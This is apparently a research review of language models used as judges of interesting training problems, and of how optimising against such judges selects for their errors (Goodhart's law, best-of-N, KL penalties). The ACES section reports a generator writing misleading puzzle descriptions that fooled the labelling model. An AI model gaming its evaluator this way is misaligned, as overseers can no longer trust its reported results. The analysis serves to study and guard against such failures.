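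GPT-3 was wrong that gathering wood would teach this agent nothing useful once it could collect wood, though most people would probably have agreed that the task was nothing new. When the researchers added a note to the prompt explaining that the agent treats synonyms as different tasks, GPT-3 changed its judgments and the agent learned 393 tasks. But they knew what to add because they had an oracle to compare with and understood how their agent read its instructions. Showing the model the agent's separate success rates on synonymous tasks would be more practical, and in preliminary trials this also led GPT-3 and GPT-4 to correct their judgments.

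### Two further environments

BabyAI is a grid world of coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. Each task is a sequence of one to five instructions. There are four kinds of instruction, such as "pick up some object", which makes 1,364 possible tasks. The agent learned 8 tasks with GPT-4 as the judge, 4 with learning progress alone and 1 with random choice. The average success rate was below 1% for every method. Here too, the researchers' prompt included worked examples that marked recombinations of known instructions as boring, and their oracle counted only the four single-instruction tasks as interesting.

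AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen, has no fixed list of tasks for a judge to filter, so GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself. Given what the agent could and couldn't do, it suggested three new tasks at a time and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks this way, compared with 2 using learning progress over randomly generated tasks and 0 using random choice. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 0.6.

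This comparison doesn't separate how interesting a task is from how feasible it is. A random task could require up to ten conditions in sequence, and most random tasks were too hard. In one example, GPT-4's proposals included picking up a knife and finding the coffee machine. GPT-4's advantage may come largely from proposing tasks that an agent can plausibly do in a kitchen.

### Generating the environment as well as the task

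In the kitchen, GPT-4 could only suggest tasks that used the objects already there. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let language models write the surroundings too. Their system generates obstacle courses, moving platforms, ball games and other challenges for a simulated robot, as follows:

1. The system picks an earlier task at random from its archive and retrieves similar ones, up to five that the robot learned and five that it failed.
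2. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, reads these and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. Claude writes a program that simulates the scene, rewards the robot and checks for success.
4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compares the task with the 10 most similar ones in the archive and answers Yes or No to whether it is interesting. The system discards the task if the answer is No.
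5. The robot trains on the task, and the result goes into the archive. If the robot fails, the system can first revise the task and try again.

The method uses interestingness twice because Claude is shown only a few earlier tasks and could repeat one of the others. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a scientist who gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new. They also argue that language models are often better at evaluating a solution than at producing one.

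The second check is easy to pass because a task needs only one of the five qualities listed in the prompt: novelty, creativity or surprise, being fun to watch, not being too easy for the robot, and usefulness to people. A dull exercise can therefore pass by being difficult. In the run the paper describes in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected only 1. This could be because nearly all of Claude's proposals were good or because the check was lenient.

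Two tasks from that run are almost identical. In both, the robot must push a two-metre cube weighing 5 kg into a round target zone on a 50-by-50-metre floor. They differ mainly in whether the robot starts from a fixed or a random position. The second may be a revision of the first, in which case GPT-4o might never have compared them.

To test whether interestingness helped, Faldor and colleagues removed it from Claude's prompt and skipped GPT-4o's check. In runs without robot training, where the system treated every task as learnable, the full version produced a significantly wider range of tasks. With only three runs per method, however, chance alone would put all three runs of one method ahead of all three runs of another 5% of the time. In five runs with training, the full version also created and solved significantly more new tasks.

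One of the paper's two measures of progress counts a solved task only if a language model also finds it interesting. That measure relies on the same kind of verdict that the system uses to select its tasks, so it isn't an outside check. The full system still did better on the other measure, which leaves out that condition. But the comparison removes both the request for interesting proposals and the second check, so it can't show which of them helped. The researchers also asked 50 people to assess videos of the robot to test the program that detects success, and they agreed with it 72.7% of the time. This study did not test the verdicts on interestingness.

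In another test, the researchers removed the request for learnable tasks from Claude's prompt but still asked for interesting ones. The robot learned none of the tasks, compared with 16 in the original run. The new prompt also asked for rich environments with many objects, which probably made the tasks harder and exaggerated the effect of removing learnability. When the researchers instead left the robot's failed tasks out of the prompt, Claude proposed similar ones again, and the robot learned only 7.

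### Judging situations instead of tasks

A judge can also guide a search within a single task. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) builds on Go-Explore, a method that saves the promising situations an agent reaches, returns to one of them, and explores from there. The original method needed hand-written rules for what to save. In one Atari game, for example, a situation counted as new if the agent reached a new location, or a known one with more keys than before. Such rules can't cover useful discoveries that nobody anticipated.

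Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 take over deciding which saved situation to return to, what to do there, and whether a new situation is "interestingly new" and worth saving. Their prompt defines an interestingly new situation as a novel one that is relevant to the task or could lead to further discoveries, so GPT-4 mostly judges whether a situation helps reach a target.

They tested the method on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can compute 10 − 4 = 6, then 13 − 9 = 4, and finish with 6 × 4 = 24. A model that has learned multiplication from text can recognise that having 6 and 4 left is promising. On 100 hard problems, the method found every solution within 150 operations. On average, it was 70.8% faster than depth-first search, which follows each line of play to its end before trying another.

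Anyone can reliably check the result without GPT-4 by confirming that an answer equals 24. But GPT-4 makes all three decisions, and its choice of arithmetic steps could account for much of the gain. The method also searches for solutions without training a solver, so it provides only indirect evidence about choosing training problems.

### Measuring difficulty and judging only the topic

Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, rely on the language model for much less. Their system, ACES, writes Python puzzles, each a short program that tests an answer. The solver has to write a program whose output passes the test. In one puzzle from the collection they start with, that output must be the digits of 8⁸⁸ split into eight-digit strings.

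ACES counts a puzzle as interesting if it is hard but solvable. Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, tries each puzzle 50 times. ACES discards the puzzles Llama never solves and scores the rest as 100 × (1 − solve rate), so a puzzle with 5 successes scores 90. Apart from the factor of 100, this is Zhao and colleagues' formula from the multiplication example. A language model then labels each puzzle with the skills it requires, from a list of 20 that includes recursion and geometry. ACES uses these labels to keep the collection varied. It picks one of 21,700 possible skill combinations, shows the generator three puzzles from nearby combinations, and asks for new puzzles that require the chosen skills.

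Pourcel and colleagues chose measured difficulty because they considered it harder to exploit than a language model's opinion. It can still be exploited, since a puzzle that accepted answers at random one time in 50 would look extremely difficult, though they never observed this. Measuring difficulty also takes a lot of computation, because each candidate needs 50 attempts.

The skill labels were easier to exploit. In preliminary experiments, the generator wrote simple puzzles with descriptions that listed the requested skills, whether or not the solution needed them. The labelling model then assigned these puzzles to rare skill combinations, so ACES used them more often as examples for later puzzles, which spread the misleading descriptions. The researchers reduced the problem by having a language model write each description separately, without seeing the requested skills. *AI Finds A Way*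 (2026) gives a different setting for this case, an experiment that began with only three puzzles, and adds that most of the skill categories filled up, which made the collection look far more varied than it was.

Because of such errors, Pourcel and colleagues also measured variety with embedding models that ACES never used. They report that, across 11 language models, ACES's puzzles were on average three times as challenging as those in existing Python benchmarks. The best model solved 47.3% of ACES's puzzles on a single attempt. But ACES selects for difficulty, and a solver wouldn't necessarily learn much from a puzzle that existing models find hard.

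### What form the verdict takes

The language models in these systems give quite different kinds of answers:

| System | Language model | What it does | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Crafter | GPT-3 Davinci | Filters a fixed list of tasks | True or False for each |
| Zhang and colleagues, BabyAI | GPT-4 | Filters a fixed list of tasks | True or False for each |
| Zhang and colleagues, AI2-THOR | GPT-4 | Proposes tasks | Three new tasks |
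| Faldor and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus, then GPT-4o | Proposes a task, then filters it | A new task, then Yes or No |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Selects and filters situations | One choice from a list, or a verdict on each |
| Pourcel and colleagues | A labelling model | Describes puzzles | A set of skills |

All the named models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results may understate how well a current model would do. The systems differ in many ways besides the form of answer, so their results can't show which form works best, but each form has some clear consequences.

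A filter can only choose among the problems it receives. A proposer doesn't have this limit, but its omissions are harder to detect because the tasks it never generates leave no record. Researchers can find a filter's mistakes by looking through the tasks it rejected, as Zhang and colleagues did with the synonyms.

Lu and colleagues either ask GPT-4 whether each new situation is interesting before saving it, or save everything and later ask GPT-4 to remove what is no longer interesting. They prefer the second option in larger environments, where early discoveries can become irrelevant and clutter the archive.

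A yes-or-no verdict is simple to apply, but it treats everything it accepts as equally interesting. In OMNI, a task that barely qualifies and an exceptional one both get a multiplier of 1, so only learning progress separates them. A numerical score can express the difference. Under Bailey and colleagues' formula, if two problems have the same solve rate, one scored 0.6 gets twice the reward of one scored 0.3. This only makes sense if the judge uses its scale consistently, and nothing in the prompt guarantees that 0.6 means the same for a geometry problem as for an algebra problem.

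In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two problems and picks the more interesting one, so it doesn't need a rating scale. Many such choices together produce a ranking. Comparing every pair among 1,000 candidates takes 499,500 judgments, although a system could compare only a sample of the pairs. The judge also has to pick a winner even if both problems are dull, and the same is true when it chooses the best item from a list, as GPT-4 does in Lu and colleagues' system. A system that relies on such choices therefore still needs some way to reject the whole batch.

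The form of the verdict also affects what a generator gains by exploiting the judge. Once a problem passes a yes-or-no judgment, the generator gains nothing by making it look more interesting, but with a score or a ranking it can benefit from every further increase, including increases that come only from the judge's errors.

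## How well language models' judgments of problems match people's

Measuring how often a model's verdicts are wrong requires something to compare them with. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-3's verdicts with a rule they had written themselves. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) collected people's ratings of maths problems and compared them with the ratings of 12 language models. "Interesting" in their study means appealing to people, and the raters could interpret the word however they liked.

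### Rating contest problems

The main comparison uses 18 problems. Mishra and colleagues took eight from American school competitions and wrote a variant of each, for instance by changing the numbers or removing a step. In one original, the task is to find the 10th number Lucius says when he counts backwards by 7s from 100, and the variant changes 10th to 5th. The other two problems were controls: a hard system of equations and "What is 28 + 13?"

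The researchers recruited 63 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, inviting only people who find maths problems interesting. Each person rated both controls and either the original or the variant of the other eight problems. They had to think about a problem for at least a minute before rating its interestingness and difficulty from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped six people who had rated 28 + 13 above 90 for interestingness. Each model got much the same instructions and rated every problem 20 times.

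The measure of agreement is R², the square of the correlation between people's average rating for each problem and the model's. It is 1 if the two sets of averages form a straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. R² ignores the overall level of the ratings, so if people's averages for three problems are 20, 40 and 60, and a model's are 80, 85 and 90, R² is 1 even though the model rates every problem as much more interesting than people do.

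People also disagree, which limits how well any model can predict their average ratings. The researchers estimated this limit by repeatedly splitting the raters into two random halves and comparing the halves' average ratings. The mean R² between the halves was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.87.

Agreement between the models and people ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, and Mistral's models did best. The 0.78 isn't directly comparable to the 0.71 agreement between two halves of the group of people, because the models were compared with the whole group's averages, which are less noisy than those of half the group. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for this, would raise 0.71 to about 0.84, so the results don't show that the best model predicts people better than other people do.

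R² also depends on which problems are in the set. Suppose people rate 28 + 13 at 5, and their ratings for the other 17 problems average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. A judge that gave 28 + 13 a score of 0 and all the others a single higher score would reach an R² of 0.63 without distinguishing between any of the contest problems. Mishra and colleagues include the controls in their 18 problems, so some of the agreement may come from models rating a trivial sum as dull, as people do.

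### The spread of opinion

An average rating of 50 can mean that everyone found a problem middling, or that half loved it and half found it dull. To compare the full distributions of ratings, Mishra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points the ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. If four people give 10, 10, 90 and 90, and a model answers 50 four times, the averages match but the distance is 40. The table gives the average distance from people's ratings for some of the models.

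| Compared with people's ratings | Distance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Other people (split halves) | 9.5 | 7.8–11.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 9.3–16.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 13.5–18.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 | 13.1–19.7 |
| Qwen 235B Thinking | 19.8 | 16.4–23.9 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 18.3–24.2 |
| o3 | 21.9 | 18.7–25.5 |

Only the interval for Mistral 7B, a small model, overlaps the human one. The distance also depends on how high the ratings are overall, so a model that rated every problem 20 points too high would be at least 20 points away on average, even if its ratings varied as much as people's.

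Mistral 7B's good result depends a lot on the randomness of its answers, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. The figures in the table come from a temperature of 1.0. At 0.3, Mistral 7B's distance rises to 19.0. Random answers are spread out, as people's are, but that similarity doesn't show that the model captures why people disagree.

To learn why people find problems interesting, the researchers surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each rated four Olympiad-level problems, but most problems got only one or two ratings, too few to compare with the models' ratings problem by problem. A question about Olympiad problems in general allowed a more useful comparison. Competitors rated how important 11 criteria, such as an elegant solution or a surprising result, are in making a problem interesting, and their answers for every criterion ranged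 from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times each, used only one or two of the four levels for a given criterion. Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B were again the exceptions.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that most models do not reflect why people find problems interesting. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on ratings, because asking one model 50 times is more like asking one person 50 times than asking 50 people. A single competitor would probably also have given much the same answer each time.

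### Interest and difficulty

Several models' ratings of how interesting a problem is are strongly correlated with their ratings of how difficult it is. Mishra and colleagues calculated the R² between each model's average interest and difficulty ratings. It was 0.96 for o3, at least 0.90 for three other reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer), and 0.86 for GPT-5. Mistral 7B had the lowest R², at 0.41.

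Some correlation between interest and difficulty ratings makes sense, since a problem like 28 + 13 is both easy and dull. The models also gave both ratings in one response, which may have raised the correlation. But o3's correlation is 0.96, so its interest ratings contain hardly any information that its difficulty ratings don't.

People do not always prefer the harder problem. In a follow-up study, they gave an average rating of 78.3 to a problem that takes only careful counting, which asks how many of the times shown by a digital clock, read as whole numbers, are divisible by 3. They gave 52.0 to a problem that calls for more algebra, which asks how many whole numbers n from 1 to 2023 make n³ + 2023 divisible by n + 2023.

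A judge that confuses interest with difficulty would add little to a training loop that already measures solve rates. If the loop multiplies the judge's score by 1 minus the solve rate, it rewards difficulty twice. The judge's score is also a worse measure of difficulty than the solve rate, because it reflects how hard a problem looks rather than how often the solver fails it.

### Problems that models write

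In a learning loop, the judge mostly evaluates machine-written problems, so the follow-up study is closer to how the judge would be used. Mishra and colleagues asked each of the 12 models for 30 interesting competition problems. Most of these were separate from the human-written competition problems on a map based on an embedding model, which suggests that the two kinds differ systematically.

The researchers then removed by hand 12 of the 90 problems written by Mistral 7B, o3 and Qwen 235B Thinking, because they had no correct answer, contradicted themselves or were otherwise invalid. All 12 came from Mistral 7B, the model whose ratings were closest to people's, and they made up 40% of its problems. o3 rejected the same 12 when the researchers asked it to do the same filtering.

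Thirty new participants rated 24 of the remaining problems, with 15 ratings per problem. The three generators did about equally well, with averages between 59 and 63. The judges agreed poorly with people. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of 0.336 (an R² of only 0.11), which was not statistically significant. The models that had agreed best with people on human-written problems did not agree best on these.

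This is a reason not to test a judge on human-written problems and then use it on generated ones. The evidence is not conclusive, because the set had only 24 problems and no obviously dull control problem to raise the correlation. With 15 raters per problem, the human averages are also uncertain, typically by more than 10 points in either direction.

A high interest rating from people doesn't guarantee that a problem is sound either. The second-highest rated problem in one batch, with an average of 75.3, asks for the remainder when d is divided by i, where two pairs of equations determine d and i. As the paper prints the problem, d is 11.4 and i is 3, so it has no ordinary whole-number answer. It passed both the manual check and the screening by o3.

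In some fields, programs can check validity more strictly. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a programming problem along with two solutions, one fast and one slow but simple, and keeps the problem only if both give the same output on every test. Of the problems that passed, 94% were correct. After a check like this, the judge only has to decide whether the problem is interesting.

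### Judging board games

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, separate judgments that have a right answer from those that don't. They used 121 grid games, most of them new variants of noughts and crosses. In one, the players need four in a row on a 7 × 7 board, but the first player can win only on a diagonal. More than 450 people judged games they had never played. The two questions were who would win and how fun the game would be, and about 20 people answered each question for each game. The researchers converted the answers about who would win into an expected payoff for the first player, between −1 and 1.

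The payoff under perfect play could be calculated or estimated for 78 games. People's average predictions had an R² of 0.62 with that payoff, compared with 0.50 for o1, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. Agreement with people's predictions also improved from GPT-4 to o3, but fell for GPT-5. In one game on a 3 × 3 board, the first player needs three in a row and may place two pieces on the first move, so they can always win. GPT-5 agreed less with people on this game because it gave the correct payoff of 1, while people's average was 0.54.

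The researchers could prompt o3 to predict something closer to perfect play, but they found it harder to get GPT-5 to imitate a novice. This difficulty could be a problem if a judge in a learning loop has to assess what a partly trained solver would find hard.

Fun has no correct value to calculate. Models that answered without written reasoning matched people's ratings poorly. Reasoning helped, but more advanced models were not consistently closer to people. For some games, people split into those who expected fun and those who didn't, and most models missed the split. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), the source of the human ratings, reports that a statistical model using data from simulated matches generally predicted fun better than language models did, though o1 was a partial exception. But the statistical model was fitted to some of the human ratings,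 an advantage the language models lacked.

Collins and colleagues also examined what six models wrote while rating how fun games were. All six mentioned how challenging the game was in at least 95% of their answers. They mentioned balance between the players in 48% to 86% of answers, depending on the model, and novelty in 48% to 74%. This is consistent with models confusing how interesting a maths problem is with how difficult it is. However, o3 labelled and counted these mentions, and the researchers checked only a few of its labels by hand.

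### Theorems that mathematicians single out

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) looks at what mathematicians choose instead of asking people for ratings. Its main source is Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. Mathlib's contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, link some from curated lists such as "100 theorems", and call some by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. Each choice is a sign that someone found the theorem important.

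Gangloff asked Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024, how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. He compared its answers with simple measurements such as the length of the statement, the size of the proof and the number of layers of earlier results beneath it. To weight these measurements, he fitted a statistical model to mathematicians' choices, then tested it on files not used in the fitting. The table shows how often each method ranks a chosen theorem above an unchosen one from the same branch of mathematics. Guessing would give 0.5.

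| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of earlier results alone | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All measurements | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge reading the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Measurements and judge combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The judge did well for a model with no training on these choices. When it could also read the proof, it matched the measurements on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes the better result on curated lists to the judge's knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and survey. This knowledge would be less help to a program exploring for new theorems, which are not in any canon yet. Combining the judge with the measurements gave the best results in every column, so the two make partly different mistakes.

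### Random error and shared bias

Combining judges helps only if their errors differ. Suppose a judge's score for a problem is typically wrong by 20 points. If the judges' errors are independent, those that are too high tend to cancel those that are too low, and the typical error of an average over four judges is 10. With 100 judges it is 2. If the errors are correlated, part of the error remains however many judges there are:

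error² = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Here σ is the typical error of one judge, n is the number of judges, and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. With σ = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the average of four judges has a typical error of 15.8, and the average of 100 has one of 14.2. Adding more judges can't bring it below 14.1. Asking one model 100 times removes only the randomness in that model's answers, so it is no substitute for using different judges.

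Mishra and colleagues' results on pooling fit this pattern. They combined the ratings of several models and measured how far the combined ratings were from people's. The worst pool they report, GPT-5 with o3, had a distance of 20.6, hardly better than either model alone. Interest ratings from OpenAI's models had an average correlation of 0.95 with each other, so combining them added little variety. The best pool, three Mistral models with o3, had a distance of 9.07, slightly less than the 9.5 between two halves of the human raters.

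That result probably overstates how well the pool matches people. Twelve models can form more than 4,000 pools, and the researchers chose the best one using the same distance and the same 18 problems as in the reported result, without testing it on new problems. A pool that reproduces the range of human opinion also isn't necessarily better at ranking problems, which is what a learning loop needs.

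Agreement among language models is weak evidence that their judgments are accurate, because models with the same bias also agree. In the board-game study, models from different companies that answered without written reasoning gave similar payoff estimates, but these were all far from people's estimates. Collins and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data gave the models similar assumptions about fairness.

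In *CHIMERA* (2026), o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked maths and physics problems without knowing who had written them. A third came from HLE, a collection that people compiled, and the rest from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both judges ranked the machine-written problems higher on average. *CHIMERA* treats this as a sign that the problems are comparable to human ones in clarity and depth. They may be, but both judges may simply prefer the way models write, and each comes from the same company as one of the generators. Only ratings from people could distinguish between these explanations.

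The clearest bias shared by 2026 models is that they understate the novelty of research questions. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave models 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. All six leading systems had a gap of between 30 and 90 percentage points between these two rates. Averaging their ordinary answers would not remove the bias, because they all share it.

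Zyskind reduced the gap by having the model make its judgment separately, checking the papers it cited, and building the answer from both. This raised Astra's rate of plain reporting from 8% to 95%. He also used graded examples to fit a rule for combining several models' ratings, and the rule predicted reviewers' novelty grades. Unlike a plain average, such a rule can correct an error that all the models share, because it is fitted to people's grades. He did not try either method against a generator trained to get high ratings from the judges, which would be a much harder test.

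### Research ideas before and after the work

A judge of training problems has to predict how valuable a problem will be before anyone has tried it. Experts face a similar task when they read research proposals, and *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well their judgments predict the results. The study used ideas about language technology that expert reviewers had already scored out of 10. Some came from human researchers and others from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team randomly assigned 43 ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts then scored the results on the same scale, without knowing where the ideas came from.

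| Score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement, human ideas | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Excitement, AI ideas | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher before the work was done, but their scores then dropped significantly more. They ended up with slightly lower scores, though with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. For most measures, an idea's score before the work was only weakly related to its score afterwards. AI ideas that were rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

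A language model that matched these human judges perfectly would have made the same mistakes. The language model's ideas appealed to the reviewers more than the ideas' results justified, although nobody had trained the system to exploit the reviewers.

Kanke (2026) ran a similar test in *rTaste* on models from autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read a recent paper, proposed five small experiments and ranked them. Other models then carried out all the experiments, and three model auditors assessed their value. Across seven papers and 415 experiments, the experiment a model ranked highest was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would be, but there was no evidence that it was a better choice than the one the model had written down first.

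The models could propose good experiments, but the ranking added little. Three models acted as auditors and judged soundness and value, and two of them also checked for earlier work. They found 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested, so the test measures agreement between models more than agreement with people or with lasting scientific value.

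### Agreement with people and usefulness to a solver

Agreement with people is the right standard if a system chooses problems for people, as a tutor does. If the aim is to train a solver, human opinion is only a stand-in for what the solver would learn. Most people would have made the same mistake with synonyms that GPT-3 made in Crafter, which shows how human opinion can differ from what a solver would learn.

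Some evidence favours trusting human taste. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six models with the work that human research communities went on to do. The models matched the communities' ideas at only 18% of the human level. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing their source gave the lowest scores to those whose ideas no human paper shared. If the models had been finding good ideas that people overlook, these proposals should have scored higher. But the reviewers were also people, and they rated each idea's chance of success rather than its actual results.

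An alternative is to train a judge on outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) gives a model two research ideas and asks which will do better on a benchmark. After training on known results, models with 8 billion parameters did better than much larger leading models. A judge of training problems could similarly learn from records of which problems improved a solver.

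*SwS* (2025) links the difficulty of problems, measured by solve rate, to later learning, without using any judge of interest. It sorted synthetic maths problems by how many of eight attempts a model got right, then trained on 40,000 from each group alongside the original problems. The medium and hard groups slowed progress on the training problems but gave longer-lasting gains on the test problems, and the hardest group's gains lasted longest.

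None of the studies that compare judges with people tests whether problems judged interesting are better for training. Mishra and colleagues, Collins and colleagues, and Gangloff do not train a solver on the problems, games or theorems their judges rate highly. OMNI trains an agent on tasks its judge accepts, but the gain could come from removing repeated tasks. A direct test would take problems with the same solve rate and topic, train one copy of a solver on those the judge rates most interesting and another on those it rates least interesting, and compare the two on new problems. A third copy, trained on the problems people rate most interesting, would show whether a judge that agrees better with people also picks better training problems.

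## Why picking the highest scores also picks the judge's errors

Zhang and colleagues predicted from Goodhart's law that tuning a generator to raise a judge's scores might make the judge a poor guide, but they did not test this. A simple model of a judge's score shows when the prediction should hold.

### True value plus error

Let V be the true value of a problem, such as how much the solver would gain from training on it. The judge can't observe V. Its score is

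S = V + E

where E is its error on that problem. In best-of-N selection, a system produces N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A candidate can score highly because V is high, because E is high, or both. The winner's error therefore tends to be positive, even if the judge's errors average zero across all candidates.

Suppose first that V and E are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For N = 16:

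1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The largest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve is 1.77 on average, so the winner scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5.
3. V and E have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any given score. The winner's true value is about 1.25.

With 1,000 candidates, the largest draw averages 3.24, so the winner scores about 4.6 and has a true value of about 2.3. The other half of its score is error. Selection is still useful, because a random pick would have a true value of 0 on average, and the winner's true value keeps rising with N.

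The even split depends on V and E having equal variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal errors, which with means of zero is

expected V at score s = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, a problem's true value is on average only a fifth of its score. The top-ranked of 16 problems then scores about 3.9 but has a true value of about 0.8.

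### A rare error with a high score

Now suppose that 1% of candidates have a flaw that the judge mistakes for a strength. They might be two-digit products inside elaborate stories. Each of these scores 6 but has a true value of −1, and the other 99% are as before. An ordinary candidate scores above 6 only about once in 90,000, so a flawed candidate wins almost every time there is one. For N = 16:

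1. The chance that no candidate is flawed is 0.99¹⁶, or about 0.85. The winner is then worth 1.25, as before.
2. The chance of at least one flawed candidate is 0.15, and the winner is then worth −1.
3. The winner's expected true value is 0.85 × 1.25 − 0.15 × 1, or about 0.9.

The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| N | True value of winner, no flawed candidates | Chance of at least one flawed candidate | Score of winner, 1% flawed | True value of winner, 1% flawed |
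|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 63% | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | over 99.9% | 6.0 | −1.0 |

The true value peaks at about N = 15 and then falls, while the score keeps rising. Anyone watching only the score would conclude that more candidates always help.

An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the flaw. The judge gives the better of two random candidates the higher score 75% of the time when no candidates are flawed, and 74% of the time when 1% are.

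### Why the largest errors matter most

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-N depends mainly on how the judge behaves in roughly the top 1/N of scores. With N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time, and testing the judge on random candidates gives little information about how it behaves there.

A very high score is better evidence of a valuable problem when large errors quickly become rare. In the first example, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from a true value of 3 and an error of 3 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 6, so it is good evidence of a valuable problem. In a heavy-tailed distribution, huge errors are hardly rarer than slightly smaller ones. In one such distribution, an error of 100 is about 90% as likely as an error of 97, so a score of 100 gives almost no information about whether the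 problem is worth 3 or 0.

Gui and colleagues prove what happens as N grows if the errors are independent of the true value and the true value has a fixed range:

- With normal errors, the winner's true value approaches the best possible.
- With Laplace errors, whose large values become rarer at a constant rate, it levels off below the best possible.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average for a random pick.

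Their simulations, with N up to 512, fit this pattern. For the mildest heavy tail, the return to average was too slow to show up.

If a judge's errors depend on quality, picking the highest-scoring candidate can be worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues found this in the worst case of a simulation where errors were normally distributed but varied more for bad candidates, so bad candidates received most of the extreme scores. One judge whose results got worse with more candidates still had a ranking accuracy of 83%. A language model could have this weakness if it has read many sensible problems but few nonsensical ones.

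El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which form applies. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates when 1% are flawed is an example of the strong form, because it selects a worse problem than a random pick would.

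### Filtering, best-of-N and training

The damage an error does also depends on how a system uses the scores. Filtering a fixed pool selects least strongly for the judge's errors. In the example with 1% flawed candidates, a filter that accepts every score above 0 keeps half of the ordinary problems and all the flawed ones. The flawed share rises only from 1% to 2%, while the average true value rises from about 0 to 0.53. Zhang and colleagues' yes-or-no verdicts are this kind of filter. A stricter filter is riskier, and one that kept only the top 1% of scores would keep almost only flawed problems.

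Best-of-100 picks a flawed problem 63% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick from the top tenth of scores. But best-of-N can only find judge errors that the generator's problems already trigger. If only one problem in a million were flawed, best-of-1,000 would pick a flawed one about 0.1% of the time.

Training the generator on the score removes this limit, because it changes which problems the generator writes. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds that a problem has a particular flaw. If the flaw starts in one problem in a million, it appears in about one in a thousand after 10 rounds and about one in two after 20. A test of the judge on the generator's early output would probably have missed the flaw.

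Something similar can happen without training if selected problems become examples for later ones. Misleading descriptions spread this way in Pourcel and colleagues' puzzle collection.

The usual brake is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output has moved from that of the original:

KL = sum over outputs of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the trained model's probability of output x and Q(x) is the original's. Training then maximises the average score minus λ × KL. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, give the formula for the resulting model:

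new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

A large λ keeps the generator close to where it started. In the running example, with λ = 2, flawed problems grow from 1% to about 14% of the output, and the average true value is 0.3. With λ = 1, flawed problems make up 60% of the output and the average falls to −0.2.

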